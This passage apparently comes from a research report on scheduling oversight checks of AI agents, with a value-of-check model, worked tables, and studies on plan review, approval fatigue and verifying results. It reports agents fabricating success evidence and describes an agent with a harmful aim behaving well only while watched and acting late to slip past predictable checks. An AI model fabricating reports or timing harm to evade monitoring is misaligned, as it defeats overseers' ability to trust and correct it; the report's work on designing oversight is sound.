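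The gains may come partly from the supervisor's greater ability and not only from its timing. The supervisor could tell the agent exactly what to search for, and the gain rose to 17.1 points when it intervened as often as possible and did much of the agent's reasoning. The comparison also doesn't separate early notes from late ones within a run, so it supports intervening during the run but doesn't show when to do so.

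### Comparing the corrections

These methods differ most in what happens when the monitor is wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs will fail, and a monitor flags 320 of those and 60 of the 600 good runs.

Stopping all 380 flagged runs saves the rest of their computation but loses the 60 that would have succeeded. If a warning rescues 12% of the flagged runs that would have failed and ruins 60% of those that would have succeeded, it gains 38 successes and loses 36. The same calculation applies to undoing a step, with rates that depend on the agent.

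Whether restarting helps depends on why the runs failed. If failures are random and each new attempt has a 60% chance of success, restarting rescues 192 runs that would have failed and loses 24 that would have succeeded. If the agent can never solve the failing tasks and always solves the others, restarting changes only the cost. A developer can tell these cases apart by running a sample of tasks several times before choosing a method.

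A clarification is less likely to ruin a good run, because it gives the agent correct information instead of casting doubt on what it has done. It helps only if missing information is the problem, and someone has to be available to supply it. The SWE-Bench Pro results suggest that a late clarification can still be worth giving if the agent can redo its work. If the agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file, no later correction will repair the damage.

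## Dividing oversight between early and late checks

A supervisor who can check a run only once or twice has to choose when. Early on, there may be little to see. Waiting provides more evidence but leaves less time to change course, and some of the damage may be permanent by then. The supervisor can compare these considerations using a simple rule.

### The value of a check

The value of a check at time t is

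V(t) = q(t) × d(t) × A(t) − [1 − q(t)] × f × h − c

Here q(t) is the chance that by time t something has gone wrong that will cause a loss if nobody steps in. The check detects it with probability d(t), and A(t) is the loss that a correction would still avoid. A(t) has to allow for corrections that fail, because detecting a problem avoids no loss if the agent ignores the warning. The middle term covers false alarms, where f is the chance of raising one in a run that is going well and h is the harm it does. Finally, c is the resources the check itself uses.

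Errors usually become easier to detect with time because they leave traces. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs, these traces typically appeared some steps after the decisive error. But a later check can prevent less of the loss, since the agent builds more work on the error and may do things that nobody can undo. However, detection can get worse if the reviewer tires or the record becomes too long to read, and the avoidable loss hardly falls if software can restore everything the agent changed.

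### Three checks compared

Suppose the budget allows one check in a run of 100 steps, and the check takes the same time at any step. All the inputs in the table are assumptions. Losses are measured in units where an undetected failure is a loss of 100. The check raises a false alarm in 10% of runs that are going well, and each false alarm is a loss of 10.

| | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
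| Chance that something is wrong (assumed) | 20% | 32% | 40% |
| Chance of detecting it (assumed) | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Loss still avoidable (assumed) | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Expected saving | 7.2 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Harm of false alarms | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cost of the check (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Value** | **4.4** | **10.8** | **8.2** |

The middle check wins, but changing one row can reverse the ranking:

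| Changed assumption | Step 10 | Step 50 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear written plan raises early detection to 80% | **11.6** | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| The finished work is easy to repair, so 60 units are avoidable at the end | 4.4 | 10.8 | **19.0** |
| Problems mostly arise late (2%, 5% and 40%) | −2.3 | −0.9 | **8.2** |

What the budget limits also matters. If it limits how much a reviewer can read, 100 steps of reading allow ten checks at step 10 in ten different runs, two checks at step 50, or one at the end. Excluding fixed overhead, these options are worth 64, 26 and 10 units, so early checks are by far the best choice.

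Several checks in the same run are worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because a problem that one check fixes is no longer there for the next. After a middle check, the final check is worth 1.9 instead of 8.2, even if corrected runs then go well and a problem missed once is no harder to find later. A middle and a final check are together worth 12.7, slightly more than a check at the beginning and one in the middle (11.7).

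### Reviewing the plan when the goal may be wrong

If the agent has misunderstood its goal, the misunderstanding is there before the first step. The only benefit of waiting to check is that the error may become easier to detect, and a written plan can reveal it almost immediately. Correcting it at the start also avoids the most loss, which fits the finding that agents on short tool-use tasks gained most from learning a missing goal early.

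People seem to pay attention when an agent presents its plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 programming sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The call an agent makes to leave planning mode accounted for 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last call before 14.7% of user interruptions. People also contribute most to the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

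People who can reject a plan may still fail to see what is wrong with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking trips. Some participants could edit the plan, and some could step in while the agent carried it out. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were good. In each group, participants' trust matched the plan's quality in at most 27% of cases for the flawed plans and at least 75% for the good ones. Most people apparently found the flawed plans plausible.

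Editing helped with one flawed plan, which had combined two payments in one step. Success on that task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing lowered the quality of all three good plans, and on one of those tasks success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Across all six tasks, editing had no reliable effect on success. Involvement in both planning and execution also increased participants' mental load. The agent used an older model. Participants also worked on assigned tasks, and people may be better at spotting a plan that misunderstands their own goal.

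Some misunderstandings can't appear in a plan because the user hasn't yet formed the relevant preference. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 web tasks with an agent. Participants often left out details, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent choose differently. Checking again at the first concrete result can catch these problems while they are still easy to fix.

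### Repeated checks for gradual drift

When an agent drifts gradually, q(t) starts low and rises throughout the run. A successful correction resets q(t), but the drift can begin again, so one early check offers little protection for the rest of a long run.

How to space the checks depends on what they cost. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, assume that an agent's expected error grows with each section it produces after a review. In their simplest model, a gap of d sections adds an error proportional to

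1 + 2 + … + d = d(d + 1)/2

Suppose a draft has ten sections and three reviews, the last at the end. Reviews after sections 3, 6 and 10 give 6 + 6 + 10 = 22 units of error, while reviews after sections 1, 3 and 10 give 1 + 3 + 28 = 32. Nearly even gaps are therefore best if reviewing takes no effort. If the reviewer has to reread the whole draft so far at each review, the nearly even schedule requires reading 19 sections. Reviews after sections 2, 5 and 10 give 24 units of error but require reading only 17 sections. If we assume that reading a section counts as much as 1.5 units of error, this schedule is better, with a total of 49.5 units against 50.5. Luo and Ding prove that when reviewing takes more effort as the draft gets longer, the gaps before successive reviews should never get shorter.

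They tested six schedules with language models acting as the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. The agent wrote the "related work" sections of 40 research papers and built ten web pages, each in ten stages. The table gives the average quality on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Reviews after stages | Research papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
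| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

On the research papers, reviews improved quality, but their timing made no clear difference to it. Early reviews mainly reduced the amount of reading. On the web pages, spreading the reviews out worked better than grouping them at the start or the end. With only ten pages and simulated reviewers, the smaller differences mean little.

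*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) also supports checking during a run. It presents a model that schedules checks to minimise the user's expected time. The schedule balances the time spent on checks against the time needed to find the first error after the last verified step and redo the work from there, so checks should be closer together where the agent is less reliable. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The study didn't compare the model's schedule with other ways of spacing the same number of checks.

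Many users rely on unscheduled interruptions instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the programming agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work in response to one user message) compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Experienced users thus seem to replace step-by-step approval with monitoring, but the figures don't measure how many problems they miss.

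Monitoring is also tiring. In interviews that Zhou, Roy and colleagues held before their main study, six of eight people said they were unsure when to check, even though they could take control at any time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that watching an agent's written plan alongside its live actions divided people's attention and made them less aware of manipulative page designs. Supervisors can't count on the agent to ask for help, either. Anthropic found that on complex tasks its agent paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, but in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, it asked in only about 3% of turns.

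### Approval just before an irreversible action

The avoidable loss from an irreversible action stays at its full value until the agent acts, then drops to almost nothing. A check well before the action may come before the agent has settled details such as which files to delete. The best time to check is therefore just before the action, when the reviewer can see exactly what the agent is about to do.

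The check still has to detect the problem, and people often miss problems when they have to approve everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a test Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and at some point a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

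Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published the test with a product announcement, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic also doesn't say how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in this test. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

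People did better with fewer requests, written in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day with 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. Rules set to "never" blocked every action they covered, but people rarely chose them.

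Approval requests can also omit information the user needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command that runs a script authorises whatever the script contains.

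One remedy is to ask the user only about actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in its February 2026 study were irreversible, which would mean eight requests per 1,000 actions if software could recognise them perfectly. A classifier that Yan built to sort tools by their consequences missed 14% of the tools a rule should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. With those error rates, about one of the eight irreversible actions would go through unchecked. The user would get about 47 requests, 40 of them about actions that could be undone, which is still far fewer than the 1,000 needed to approve every action.

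Another remedy is to make actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins where the task allows them. With these, much of the loss can still be avoided after the agent has acted, so a later check can replace an approval request.

### Verifying the result independently

A false report of success usually can't be caught early because the agent hasn't written it yet. In the Terminal-Bench failures, most fabrication began after the run had locked in. A check at the end can still prevent most of the harm if it comes from people relying on the report, for instance by releasing software that doesn't work.

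Reading the report more carefully doesn't help much, since a fabricated report can look just like an honest one. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that even an accurate summary can hide the step where the decisive action happened. In their study of long-running agents, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a specific fault.

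Verification has to use evidence that the agent couldn't have shaped, such as tests it can't edit or a fresh inspection of the files. A person doesn't have to do all of this work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't point out to the user, along with the evidence for them. A monitor that can do this would give the user a few specific claims to verify instead of the whole record.

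The value of a final check also depends on how common false reports are. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis that found overstated success in 1.8% of their sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 26% of failed Terminal-Bench runs with fabricated evidence, because it measures something different and covers all sessions, not only failures. At 1.8%, a lengthy manual check of every session would rarely be worth the time unless a false report could do serious damage, but automatic tests take little enough effort to run every time.

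### How much to put at the start

Front-loading checks makes the most sense when most problems come from the instructions or the plan. Early checks can then prevent the most loss, require the least reading, and happen before reviewers tire. In Luo and Ding's model, if the effort of reviewing rises steeply enough with the length of the work, the best schedule puts every review at the beginning.

That result depends on error growing in the same predictable way after every review. Work done after the last review also goes unchecked, and in the web-page experiment, reviewing only the first three stages gave the lowest quality of any schedule that included reviews. The assumption about error growth does not hold for an agent with a harmful aim. Its good early behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave later, because it may act on the aim only when an opportunity arises late in the run, or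 behave well only while it expects someone to be watching.

Making some checks unpredictable reduces this weakness. If a reviewer can inspect 20 of 100 steps, inspecting the first 20 will never catch a harmful act at step 80. Choosing the 20 at random gives a 20% chance of inspecting that step, and a 68% chance of inspecting at least one harmful step if there are five. Random checks suit harm that leaves several chances to notice it and time to respond. They would still miss a single irreversible act 80% of the time, so such an act needs its own approval however well the run began.
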